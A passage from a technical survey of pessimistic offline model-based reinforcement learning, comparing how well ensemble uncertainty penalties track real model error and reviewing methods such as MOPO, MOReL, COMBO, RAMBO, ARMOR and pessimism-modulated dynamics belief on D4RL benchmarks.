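On hopper medium, the wrong rewards worked better than the true one. Longer episodes in that dataset have higher returns, so avoiding a fall is most of the task. The medium-replay data allow many ways of staying upright, some of them slow, so the reward matters more there. On halfcheetah, where all episodes have the same length, the wrong rewards did worse than imitation. CQL, which is less reliably pessimistic, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on walker2d medium when the rewards were zero.

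The set-up helped in two ways. Li and colleagues removed transitions in which a body falls, because a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling. They also used true scores to tune ATAC's degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward, which gave the method some information about the real task.

By the same reasoning, if the dataset covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within it, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. To test this, Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe transitions from 16 datasets of simulated navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method on each task. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was about three to six times the limit.

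None of the five algorithms learns a dynamics model, but Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a variant of MOReL. The variant learns the reward as well as the dynamics, and it treats a state-action pair as known only if all models that fit the data almost equally well agree there. Its policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, even if leaving the data carried an extra penalty, up to a limit set by the HALT penalty. The possible shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

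The proof assumes finitely many states and a set of models flexible enough to disagree at any unrecorded state-action pair. Under these assumptions, only recorded pairs count as known, so the model cannot generalise beyond the data as Kidambi and colleagues wanted. Four neural networks, however, may agree on an unrecorded pair, in which case the policy is not penalised for visiting it.

The general theorem also requires that some policy can stay within the data indefinitely, that leaving the data slightly more often does not bring a large gain in the recorded reward, and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough to outweigh any such gain. The data must also have the positive bias, which depends on how people collected them. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can conflict with the user's intentions, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. If the recorded decisions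 discriminate against a group of people, a pessimistic policy may preserve the discrimination, and relabelling the rewards will not easily remove it.

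## Whether the penalties track true model error

The guarantees of MOPO and MOReL depend on how well their uncertainty estimates track the model's real errors, which neither algorithm can check offline. Lu and colleagues used the MuJoCo simulator to make this check, comparing six uncertainty formulas with the model's real errors on halfcheetah and hopper.

### Six formulas

All six formulas use the same ensemble of probabilistic networks. Member i predicts a distribution pᵢ over the next state, with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. The last two columns show each formula's results for the five members of the PETS example.

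| Measure | Formula | Near the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Largest pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | 0.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble variance | average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²), minus μ*² | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log pᵢ(s′) | 0.04 | 438 |
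| Leave-one-out divergence | KL(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) | 0.05 to 0.61 | 1.6 to 3.7 |

MOPO uses the largest variance predicted by any model in the ensemble, and MOReL uses the largest difference between any two models' predictions. The ensemble variance is the total variance described in the PETS section, which combines noise and disagreement between the models.

The log-likelihood variance comes from LOMPO, an offline method for image data. LOMPO draws a next state s′ from one member, computes the log density that each member assigns to s′, and takes the variance across members. The table uses s′ = 1. Each log density depends on the squared distance between s′ and the member's mean, divided by the predicted noise variance, and taking the variance squares this ratio. Ten times as much disagreement therefore multiplies the measure by 10,000, and halving the predicted noise variance quadruples it.

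M2AC uses the leave-one-out divergence. The method picks one ensemble member at random and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between that member and a single Gaussian p₋ᵢ fitted to the others. The result depends on which member is picked, and near the data in the example it is 0.05 for the middle member and 0.61 for either outermost member.

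### Two tests against real errors

In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and evaluated it on the other datasets for the same simulated robot, which different policies had collected. They compared each uncertainty measure with the squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states.

The second test uses the data that a policy generates when it exploits the model:

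1. Train policies inside the model for 500 iterations without any penalty, from four random seeds.
2. Run them in both the model and MuJoCo, and keep the five whose returns the model overestimates most.
3. Run those five in the model and record every measure at every step.
4. Load each simulated state into MuJoCo, apply the same action, and compare the result with the model's prediction.

Some simulated states could not occur in reality. MuJoCo accepted nearly all of them, but Lu and colleagues had to limit extreme values to between −10 and 10, so the "true" next state is slightly artificial in those cases.

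The table gives a rank correlation and a linear correlation for each test, both averaged over the datasets. The rank correlation is 1 if the measure puts all the errors in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The linear correlation is 1 only if the measure rises in a straight line with the error.

| Measure | Other policies' data, halfcheetah | Other policies' data, hopper | Exploited rollouts, halfcheetah | Exploited rollouts, hopper |
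|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
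| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The ensemble standard deviation and variance ranked model errors best, and MOPO's and MOReL's measures did nearly as well. The leave-one-out divergence was almost useless for this on halfcheetah. Lu and colleagues note that it was designed for online learning with much less data, and that the log-likelihood variance was meant for a latent model with better-behaved dynamics.

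On halfcheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and true model error fell from 0.82 in the first test to 0.61 in the second. On hopper it stayed at 0.79, so the drop depends on the task. Disagreement has also failed to track error under distribution shift in an image-based model, for which *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 under the task policy and 0.03 under random actions.

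### What a rank correlation of 0.6 lets through

The second test matters more for safety because it covers the transitions that pessimism is supposed to guard against. Training a policy selects for model errors that favour it, whereas the data in the first test were not selected for error. Even the second test may be too easy, because Lu and colleagues trained the exploiting policies without a penalty. Training with the penalty would also have selected for errors that the penalty misses.

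A rough calculation for halfcheetah can assume that the measure and the error follow a joint normal distribution, after rescaling if necessary. At a rank correlation of 0.61, the measure would then put about 28% of random pairs of transitions in the wrong order, compared with 19% at 0.82. An algorithm that discarded the tenth of transitions with the highest penalties would miss about 60% of the worst tenth of errors at 0.61, compared with 40% at 0.82. At 0.61, about one in eleven of those worst errors would get a penalty below the median. A policy needs to find only a few such errors, because it can return to them in every rollout.

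Lu and colleagues also pooled the exploited rollouts from both bodies and tested each measure as an alarm for large errors, defined as the worst 10%, 5% or 1%. The ensemble variance was higher for a randomly chosen large error than for a randomly chosen other transition about 90% of the time for the worst 10%, and 93% for the worst 1%. But large errors are rare, so many alarms were false. Average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over a range of thresholds, was 0.56 for the worst 10% and 0.27 for the worst 1%. These scores are far better than the 0.10 and 0.01 expected from random alarms, but a threshold strict enough to stop most of the worst errors also stops many accurate predictions.

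### Ranking errors and sizing them

A measure can rank errors correctly and still get their sizes wrong. Suppose three transitions have errors of 1, 2 and 10, and a measure gives them 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation is 1, but no single weight makes the penalties match all three errors. A weight of 1 matches the first two but falls 7 short on the third. A weight of 10/3 matches the third but makes the other two penalties more than three times as large as they need to be.

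MOPO's lower bound depends on the size of the penalties, whereas MOReL's detector requires only that they be in the right order and that the threshold be well placed. Neither correlation tests the penalties' absolute size. If a penalty were always a tenth of the error, both correlations would be 1 but the bound would fail everywhere, although making the penalty weight ten times larger would fix this.

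Lu and colleagues preferred to judge the measures by rank correlation because it is robust to outliers and to the shape of a measure's distribution. However, their tuning results suggest that shape also affects performance. The ensemble variance and standard deviation rank transitions almost identically, but the variance spreads out the high values. In their search for good settings, the variance never did well on hopper but brought large gains on halfcheetah.

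Benechehab and colleagues tested more directly whether the size of the predicted uncertainty matches the error, using held-out transitions from each hopper dataset. The true values clustered around the 50th percentile of the ensemble's predictions, when they should have been spread evenly across the percentiles, so the ensemble overstated its error. On the medium dataset, the largest gap between the observed and ideal cumulative frequencies was 0.23 for the ensemble, 0.12 for a single network and 0.06 for their autoregressive model. They suggest that each member's own variance is already about right, so adding the disagreement between members makes the predicted distribution too wide.

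This error is the opposite of the dangerous one, but it occurs on familiar data. An ensemble can be too cautious near the data and too confident far from it, so shrinking every uncertainty estimate to correct the first fault would worsen the second. The recalibration method described in the PETS section has the same limitation. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) also tested a learned robot model and, as its title suggests, found that the uncertainty estimates ranked errors correctly but misjudged their size.

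### Model error and distance from the data

Ensemble penalties track model error more closely than distance from the data, although pessimism is often described as keeping the policy near the data. Lu and colleagues repeated the detection test with a second target, the distance from a simulated state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The ensemble standard deviation detected the worst 10% of model errors with an average precision of 0.55, and the most distant 10% of pairs with an average precision of 0.38.

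The two targets, model error and distance from the training data, do not always match. In one hopper rollout, the model made a bad prediction at a point that closely resembled its training data, and later predicted accurately at points far from the data. Large distances tended to follow spikes in model error, presumably because a bad prediction takes the rollout into unfamiliar states.

Lu and colleagues think this may help explain why model-based methods succeed. A penalty on distance from the data would discourage an unfamiliar action even if the model predicted its result correctly, whereas a penalty on model error would not. But low disagreement far from the data does not always mean the predictions are accurate. Neural networks can map very different inputs to similar internal representations, so all the ensemble members may represent an unfamiliar state as if it were a familiar one.

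Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, went back to distance. Their measure needs no ensemble:

u = log(1 + distance from (s, a, s′) to its nearest neighbours in the dataset)

In experiments, SUMO tracked the model's error better than common ensemble measures and improved both MOPO and a modified MOReL. The seemingly contrary result from Lu and colleagues used a different distance, which covers only the state s and action a, while SUMO's also includes the predicted next state s′. If the model predicts an implausible landing after a familiar leap, s and a are close to the data but s′ is not, so SUMO's uncertainty estimate u rises. The distance used by Lu and colleagues would miss this error. SUMO still penalises correct predictions in unfamiliar regions, so it gives up some of the model's ability to generalise.

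### Ensemble size and rollout length

MOPO trains seven networks, generates transitions with the best five, and computes the penalty from all seven. MOReL uses four networks for both purposes. Lu and colleagues found that no single ensemble size was best. Adding networks improved the penalty's correlation with model error in some settings and worsened it in others, and sometimes improved the rank correlation while weakening the linear correlation.

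Penalties that take a maximum over ensemble members also tend to grow as members are added, even if the members' typical disagreement stays the same. If the members' means are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest pairwise difference averages 2.1 with four members and 3.3 with twelve. A weight tuned for four members would then make the penalty over 50% too large with twelve. The ensemble standard deviation changed least as members were added, which makes its weight easier to tune.

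Longer rollouts worked better than the short ones used in MOPO, provided the penalty was also larger. Over 30,000 simulated rollouts, the median error generally rose with rollout length, as the theory of compounding error suggests. In individual rollouts, though, the error spiked, and the model's predictions often became accurate again afterwards. After a spike, a rollout no longer shows what would have followed from its starting state, but its later transitions can still be useful training data. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the inaccurate steps without ending the rollout.

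Their automated search could choose any of the six formulas, ensembles of up to 15 models and rollouts of up to 50 steps. It chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of the twelve locomotion datasets and MOPO's formula on the other three. On six datasets, it chose rollouts of 37 steps or more. The tuned settings beat MOPO by a statistically significant margin on nine datasets. Because the search changed all these settings at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better uncertainty estimates.

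The same approach helped less on robot-hand tasks with sparse rewards. On expert data for manipulating a pen, tuning raised the score from 15.1 to 50.6, but the model-free method CQL scored 107.0.

### Choosing the penalty weight offline

The search evaluated each setting by running the resulting policy in MuJoCo, which an offline user can't do. Using these runs only to choose the better of two settings for each dataset gave an average score of 57.8, which closes more than half of the gap between the single setting (49.0) and the full search (65.2).

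The single setting used the rule from the MOPO section that keeps the average penalty on the recorded data at 1, so λ settles at 5 if u averages 0.2. This removes the effect of the units of u, but someone still has to choose the target of 1, and how large a penalty that is depends on the reward scale. An expert earns about 3.2 per step on hopper and 12.1 on halfcheetah, so a penalty of 1 takes away 31% of that reward on hopper and 8% on halfcheetah.

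The problem extends beyond MOPO. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that published scores often reflect how much online tuning each team did. They propose that each method should include a fixed range for every setting, the same for all datasets. To evaluate a method, they train policies with randomly drawn settings and give a selection algorithm a limited number of real episodes to find the best policy. On tasks other than locomotion, none of MOPO, MOReL and the later model-based method COMBO ranked higher than sixth out of ten or beat imitation, regardless of the number of trial episodes. All three were developed on MuJoCo locomotion tasks.

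A few real trials may not help. In tests of a model-free method on hopper, Jackson and colleagues found policies with mediocre average returns but occasional very good episodes. For a while, trying more policies made the selection algorithm more likely to pick one of these.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose settings without any real trials. Their method, TOReL, first tunes the ensemble using two quantities, both scaled by the predicted noise:

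- E, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction
- V, the average squared spread of the members' predictions around that mean

TOReL searches for settings that make E + V small while keeping E and V roughly equal. If E is much larger than V, the ensemble is overconfident. Comparing the two checks the size of the uncertainty as well as its ranking. TOReL then trains a policy with each candidate value of λ, or of any other policy setting, runs each policy in the ensemble's models, and keeps the value that gives the highest median return.

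For a related algorithm that maximises average return across the models, Fellows and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2R_max × √(1 − exp(−(E + V)/(1 − γ)))

where R_max is the largest possible loss, and E and V are averages over the states and actions that a policy visits in the real environment, for the worst-case policy. With γ = 0.99, the bound says nothing once E + V exceeds about 0.003. An offline user also can't measure E on those states, only on the recorded data. The match between E and V may therefore hold near the data and fail where the new policy goes.

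TOReL's predicted returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real returns in 18 of 28 tuning tasks, including some with MOPO and MOReL. For one model-free algorithm, online tuning needed between 5,000 and 36,000 real steps to match TOReL on four datasets, and never matched it on walker2d within the budget. These results are useful, but the other ten tasks lacked such a correlation, so the predictions cannot always be trusted. Using the model to choose λ is also circular. If λ is too small and the policy exploits an error that most of the members share, the median predicted return rises and TOReL may select that λ.

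Fellows and colleagues also tested whether the related algorithm could predict its own real return. On datasets they had collected for broad coverage, its average error was 120 on halfcheetah, counting only cases where E and V matched, and 70 on hopper. A standard offline evaluation method was off by 470 and 550, respectively. On small halfcheetah datasets, E and V did not match, which correctly indicated that the prediction was unreliable. They acknowledge that estimates become biased when coverage is poor and expect a rise in V to reveal the problem, but this works only if the members disagree where coverage is poor.

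Another option is to adjust the penalty during training. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a penalty on safety costs, switching between several candidate weights because choosing one fixed weight would typically require trials in the real environment. Benechehab and colleagues partly avoid such trials by selecting the dynamics model for its accuracy and calibration on held-out data, but they still used real returns to choose the final policy. On most hopper datasets, calibration-related scores were among the best predictors of the policy's return, though the study compared only three kinds of model.

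## COMBO and RAMBO, pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

In practice, MOPO and MOReL both use an ensemble to estimate the model's error heuristically. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *COMBO* that such heuristics are unreliable for deep networks and complex datasets, and that offline learning does not need them. Tianhe Yu, the first author, also led the work on MOPO. COMBO applies pessimism directly to the Q-values, while a later method, RAMBO, applies it by changing the dynamics model.

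### Conservative Q-learning

COMBO extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), the model-free method in several of the earlier comparisons. CQL adds a term to the critic's usual squared error:

loss = β × (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Both averages in the first term use recorded states. E_μ is taken over actions sampled from a broad distribution μ, and E_data over the recorded actions. Minimising the loss therefore lowers the Q-values of actions sampled from μ and raises those of recorded actions. The weight β sets the strength of this effect.

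If a table could hold every Q-value, each update would give

Q(s, a) = target − β × (μ(a | s) − π_β(a | s)) / π_β(a | s)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the data contain a familiar action 90% of the time in some state and an unfamiliar one 10% of the time, while μ picks each half the time. With β = 1, CQL raises the value of the familiar action by 0.44 and lowers that of the unfamiliar one by 4. The penalty grows without limit as an action becomes rarer in the data.

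CQL trains its critic only at recorded states. Yu and colleagues argue that this can make CQL too cautious, and that a model could supply more states to learn from.

### How COMBO changes the Q-values

COMBO trains an ensemble and simulates short rollouts, as MOPO does, but leaves the simulated rewards alone. It lowers Q-values on simulated state-action pairs and raises them on recorded ones:

loss = β × (E_ρ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_mix[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

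Here ρ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy reaches in the model. The squared error uses a mixture with a fraction f of recorded transitions and 1 − f of simulated ones. In the table version, each update gives

Q(s, a) = target − β × (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / d_mix(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the pair's share of the data and d_mix(s, a) its share of the mixture. With the same two actions, f = 0.5 and β = 1, COMBO raises the familiar action's value by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and lowers the unfamiliar one's by 0.4/0.3 = 1.33.

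Subtracting a number from the target has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward, so in this idealised form COMBO also penalises the reward. Unlike MOPO's penalty, COMBO's depends on how much more often the policy visits a state-action pair than the pair appears in the data, not on the model's accuracy there. If the simulated transitions come from the current policy, every unrecorded pair it visits receives a penalty of β/(1 − f), or 2β when f = 0.5, even if the model predicts the outcome perfectly. With a neural network, the penalty follows this rule only approximately, because the network generalises between similar pairs.

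### The lower bound

Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough β, the Q-values COMBO learns do not exceed the true ones on average over the starting states. Let ν be the average of (ρ − d)/d_mix over the pairs that the policy visits in the model. The argument has the form

average learned value ≤ average true value + errors − βν/(1 − γ)

The errors come from the limited data and from the learned model. ν is never negative, and it is zero only if f = 0 or the policy's simulated visits match the data exactly. In the example, ν is (−0.57 + 1.33)/2 = 0.38. A large enough β then makes the last term outweigh the errors.

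The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and sampling errors that shrink with the square root of the number of visits to each state-action pair. Calculating how large β must be also requires a bound on the model's total error. COMBO therefore still requires knowing how wrong the model is, but it needs only one number for the whole problem, while MOPO needs one for every state-action pair.

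The bound covers only the average over starting states, so it doesn't rule out overestimates at individual states. COMBO can overestimate Q-values especially at states that are common in the data and rare in the policy's rollouts. In the example, the adjustment raises the average value on the data by 0.9 × 0.57 − 0.1 × 1.33 = 0.38. CQL's corresponding bound, ignoring sampling error, holds at every recorded state. Yu and colleagues present COMBO's lower conservatism as an advantage, and they give a condition under which its average value on the data is at least as high as CQL's.

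A second result compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy. Its return can fall short by at most

f × sampling error + (1 − f) × model error − βC/(1 − γ)

with factors of about 1/(1 − γ)² in the two error terms. One can thus rely more on the data or more on the model, whichever is better. C is a lower limit on how much larger ν is for the learned policy than for the behaviour policy, and the theorem assumes that C is positive. The formula seems to promise unlimited improvement as β rises, which is impossible because returns are bounded. A large β forces the policy back towards the data, so C has to shrink.

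### COMBO's results

The strongest results come from tasks that differ from the one the data-collecting agent was learning. Two of these, the jumping half-cheetah and the angled ant, are from the MOPO experiments. In the third, a robot arm has to learn to close a door using data from policies trained to open one. The table gives average returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the door.

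| Task | Best episode in the data | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL | CQL with MBPO rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah jumping | 1,809 | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 | 4,053 |
| ant at 30 degrees | 2,312 | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 | 809 |
| door closing | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% | 62.7% |

The last column shows a method that adds simulated data to CQL's training but still applies CQL's penalty at recorded states. It did much worse than COMBO on all three tasks, so performance depends on the states at which the critic lowers its values.

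To explain why MOPO did worse, Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line between its uncertainty estimate and the model's true error on the jumping and ant tasks, and found that the estimate predicted the error poorly. This is fair evidence against MOPO's estimate on these tasks, but they didn't test any other estimates. Lu and colleagues later found that other measures, including disagreement, ranked errors somewhat better.

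COMBO scored highest among reinforcement learning methods on nine of the twelve original D4RL locomotion datasets, though imitation learning narrowly beat it on one of those nine, hopper medium-expert. COMBO averaged 66.8, slightly above MOReL's 64.4. MOReL scored much higher on the random datasets for hopper (53.6 against 17.9) and walker2d (37.3 against 7.0).

COMBO also worked from camera images, using a dynamics model that predicts in a compact learned representation. After training on expert data alone, COMBO opened a door in 96.7% of trials, while LOMPO, which penalises uncertainty in a similar model, never succeeded. Both methods reached 100% when the data also included less skilled attempts, and they scored about the same on an image-based walking task.

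COMBO still needs a penalty weight, β, and its scores depend heavily on it. Raising β from 0.5 to 5 increased the score from 1.9 to 81.9 on walker2d medium but lowered it from 55.1 to 9.3 on halfcheetah medium-replay. Yu and colleagues chose β without real trials, by taking the value that made E_ρ[Q] − E_data[Q] lowest at the end of training. This method gave the better of these two values on all nine datasets for which they list both. It is more practical than tuning in MuJoCo, although nine datasets from three bodies can't show how far it generalises.

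He counts the absence of an uncertainty estimate as COMBO's key improvement over MOPO and MOReL. Lu and colleagues questioned whether COMBO's advantage came from dropping the estimate or from implementation details. COMBO's ablations give this doubt some support. On hopper medium, it scored 97.2 when the simulated rollouts used random actions and 52.6 when they used the learned policy. COMBO also used lower learning rates than MOPO. On every task except hopper, Yu and colleagues preferred to lower Q-values at recorded states as well as simulated ones, which departs from the version in the theory.

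The comparison used MOPO's published scores, so no experiment changed only the penalty. The search by Lu and colleagues, which kept an explicit uncertainty penalty, reached an average of 65.2, close to COMBO's 66.8, though it chose settings by their returns in the real environment. The door and jumping results are harder to explain this way, but those experiments also didn't test COMBO with MOPO's penalty in place of its own.

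### RAMBO, a model trained against the policy

Like COMBO, *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) avoids uncertainty estimates as unreliable, but it leaves the critic's loss unchanged. It treats offline learning as a two-player game in which the policy is trained to raise its return in the model, and the model is trained to lower that return while still fitting the data. Where the data determine what happens, the model's predictions can change little. Elsewhere the model can learn to predict bad outcomes, which discourages the policy from going there.

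The formal problem, which they take from theoretical work by Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun, is

maximise over π the minimum over T̂ of V(π, T̂)

subject to E_data[TV(T̂_fit, T̂)²] ≤ ξ

V(π, T̂) is the expected return of policy π in model T̂, T̂_fit is the ordinary model fitted to the data, TV is the total variation distance, and ξ limits how far the adversarial model may depart from the fitted one. The average covers only recorded pairs, so the constraint does not restrict the model on any others. If the model were a table, the worst model the constraint allows would send every unrecorded action to the worst available state, much as MOReL sends such actions to HALT.

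If the true dynamics satisfy the constraint, the policy's return in the worst model can't exceed its real return. With high probability, the policy is also nearly as good as any other policy that the data cover well. Both results require ξ to be large enough for the constraint to include the true dynamics. The constraint is therefore another form of uncertainty estimate, since it allows a narrow range of dynamics on the data and any dynamics elsewhere. It also suits MuJoCo badly, because the total variation distance there is always 1, so a ξ large enough to include the true dynamics would allow every model.

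To make the model worse for the policy, Rigter and colleagues adapt the policy gradient, a standard way of making successful actions more probable. They simulate a transition and compare how it turned out with what the critic expected:

surprise = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

The update makes a next state and reward less probable if the surprise is positive and more probable if it is negative. For example, if Q(s, a) is 10 and the model can lead to outcomes worth 12 or 8, repeated updates shift the model's prediction towards the outcome worth 8. The critic that trains the policy also supplies these values, so RAMBO needs no second critic.

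The practical algorithm replaces the constraint with a weighted sum:

model loss = λV(π, T̂) − E_data[log T̂(s′, r | s, a)]

The second term is the usual loss for fitting recorded transitions. The weight λ is only 0.0003 on the benchmarks, so this loss dominates wherever there are data. Nothing now enforces ξ. How pessimistic the model becomes where there are no data depends on λ, the amount of training and how the network generalises. If λ is too large, training can become unstable and the Q-values can become extremely negative.

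RAMBO first fits an ensemble to the dataset, as MOPO does, and then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

1. Simulate rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states with the current policy.
2. Make 1,000 updates to the policy and critic with SAC, using equal amounts of recorded and simulated data.
3. Make 1,000 updates to the model with the loss above.

In a small example, the state is a single number, higher states give higher rewards, and the dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary model extrapolated the upward trend and predicted the best outcome near an action of 1, so a policy trained in it chose that action. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still fitted the recorded actions but predicted low states for other actions. The policy then chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

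### RAMBO's results and the value of the adversary

On the revised D4RL locomotion datasets, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, 64.1 for COMBO and 34.5 for MOPO. It did best on the medium and medium-replay data and relatively badly on medium-expert. The comparison with COMBO is doubtful because eight of the twelve COMBO scores that Rigter and colleagues list are identical to those in COMBO's own paper, which used the older datasets.

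The average of 68.9 is also inflated because it is based on the best of three settings for each dataset, chosen by real returns. One of the three sets λ to zero and so has no adversary, and it performed best on four of the twelve datasets. When Rigter and colleagues chose the setting offline, by looking for low and stable Q-values, the average fell to 65.5.

The main ablation kept RAMBO's rollout lengths but removed the adversarial updates, and the average score dropped from 68.9 to 57.9. The RAMBO paper's results for individual settings allow a stricter comparison, in which every dataset has five-step rollouts and only the adversary differs. Each cell gives the score with adversarial training first, then the score without it.

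| Data | halfcheetah | hopper | walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 38.2 / 40.0 | 21.3 / 15.1 | 0.2 / 11.5 |
| medium | 77.6 / 75.5 | 92.8 / 47.5 | 76.8 / 86.9 |
| medium-replay | 68.9 / 64.7 | 93.5 / 36.7 | 62.1 / 85.0 |
| medium-expert | 93.7 / 92.9 | 83.3 / 77.6 | 31.7 / 50.8 |

RAMBO's average score is 61.7 with the adversary and 57.0 without it. Nearly all the benefit comes from two hopper datasets. The adversary made little difference on halfcheetah and lowered the score every time on walker2d, though some of the walker2d results varied greatly between runs. Rigter and colleagues suggest investigating which problems need no pessimism, and a later test with perfect models is relevant to that question.

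Even with this kind of pessimism, model-based methods did poorly in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. RAMBO averaged 11.2 over six versions of the task and COMBO 22.9, while MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all of them. The best model-free method averaged 63.0. One suggested explanation is that policies trained in a model are too aggressive and run into walls.

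### The Single Transition example

Rigter and colleagues built a one-step problem to compare how the policy learns in RAMBO and COMBO. The agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 and receives a reward. The dataset covers four narrow bands of actions, near −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, with average rewards of 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. All other actions earn 0.5.

COMBO lowers the Q-values of unrecorded actions from the start, which leaves a separate peak over each band of recorded actions. A policy that improves by small uphill steps can get stuck on a lower peak. In the run that Rigter and colleagues illustrate, the policy settled near 0.1, with an expected reward of 1.25, and did not reach the better actions near 0.7. RAMBO's Q-values for unrecorded actions start too high, and valleys form between the bands only as the model becomes more pessimistic. By then, the policy has usually reached the best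 band.

Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41, with COMBO using the best of five values of β. The difference was statistically significant but small, on a problem designed to have several peaks. Still, it shows that pessimism can keep the policy from finding the best action that the data support, however accurate the penalty is. Early optimism does no damage here, because the policy acts only in the model until training ends, but RAMBO may need more iterations to reach a good policy.

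### ARMOR and pessimism relative to a reference policy

Planning for the worst model in a set requires deciding which models are plausible, but not assigning them probabilities. In his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) notes the usual objection that this can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to guard against a very unlikely one. Two other methods keep the set of models but use the worst case differently.

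The first, *ARMOR* (2022), keeps every model that fits the data within a tolerance α of the best-fitting one. It then compares the new policy with a reference policy, such as the controller already in use:

maximise over π the minimum over M of J(π, M) − J(π_ref, M)

where J is the expected return in model M. Suppose there are two plausible models. In the first, the reference policy earns 100 and a new policy 40. In the second, they earn 20 and 30. The new policy has the better worst case, 30 against 20, so ordinary pessimism chooses it and loses 60 if the first model is right. ARMOR gives the new policy a score of −60 and the reference a score of 0, and keeps the reference.

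The reference policy always scores 0 against itself, so the chosen policy must score at least 0 in its worst model. If the true environment is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the reference. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this protection holds over a known range of pessimism settings, even if the reference policy did not collect the data. This makes α much easier to choose, since too wide a set makes ARMOR keep the reference instead of something worse. But like the other methods, ARMOR has to assume that the truth lies within its range of uncertainty, and the guarantee fails if none of the candidate models is accurate.

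### Pessimism-modulated dynamics belief

In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) criticise both reward penalties and fixed sets of models. A penalty such as MOPO's lowers the reward whenever the next state is uncertain, even if the plausible next states lead to equally good futures and the uncertainty does no harm. A fixed set treats an unlikely model the same as a likely one and lets a single bad model determine the policy.

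Their method starts from a belief, a probability distribution over possible dynamics. At each simulated step it draws N candidate predictions, ranks them by the value of the states they lead to, and continues with the k-th worst. Setting N = 10 and k = 2 resembles sampling from a belief that gives the most weight to dynamics near the 11th percentile of value. Raising N makes the method more pessimistic, and raising k makes it less so. With N = k = 1 it becomes ordinary model-based training.

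Guo and colleagues used these two values on all 18 of their D4RL datasets and averaged 88.2. EDAC, a model-free method that uses an ensemble of critics and had separate settings for each dataset, averaged 85.2. On the twelve datasets that RAMBO also used, Guo and colleagues averaged 79.9 and RAMBO averaged 68.9.

They also tested for overconfidence directly by comparing the return in the pessimistic simulation with the real return. The table gives both returns as normalised scores on the medium datasets, with N = 10.

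| k | hopper, simulated | hopper, real | walker2d, simulated | walker2d, real | halfcheetah, simulated | halfcheetah, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 106.2 | 33.3 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 105.2 | 106.8 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 106.6 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 105.1 | 70.1 | 77.3 |

At k = 1 and k = 2, the simulated return never exceeded the average real return. At k = 3, the hopper policy scored 106.6 in simulation, but its real score was 90.8, with much greater variation between runs. The same setting gave the best real scores on the other two bodies. An offline user would see only the simulated scores, which rose with k on all three.

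The method computes no uncertainty score, but the belief in these experiments was an ensemble of equally likely members. An error shared by all the members would therefore appear in all ten candidates. Guo and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or data from related tasks to form a better belief, and warn that an overly aggressive belief could still lead to high-risk behaviour.

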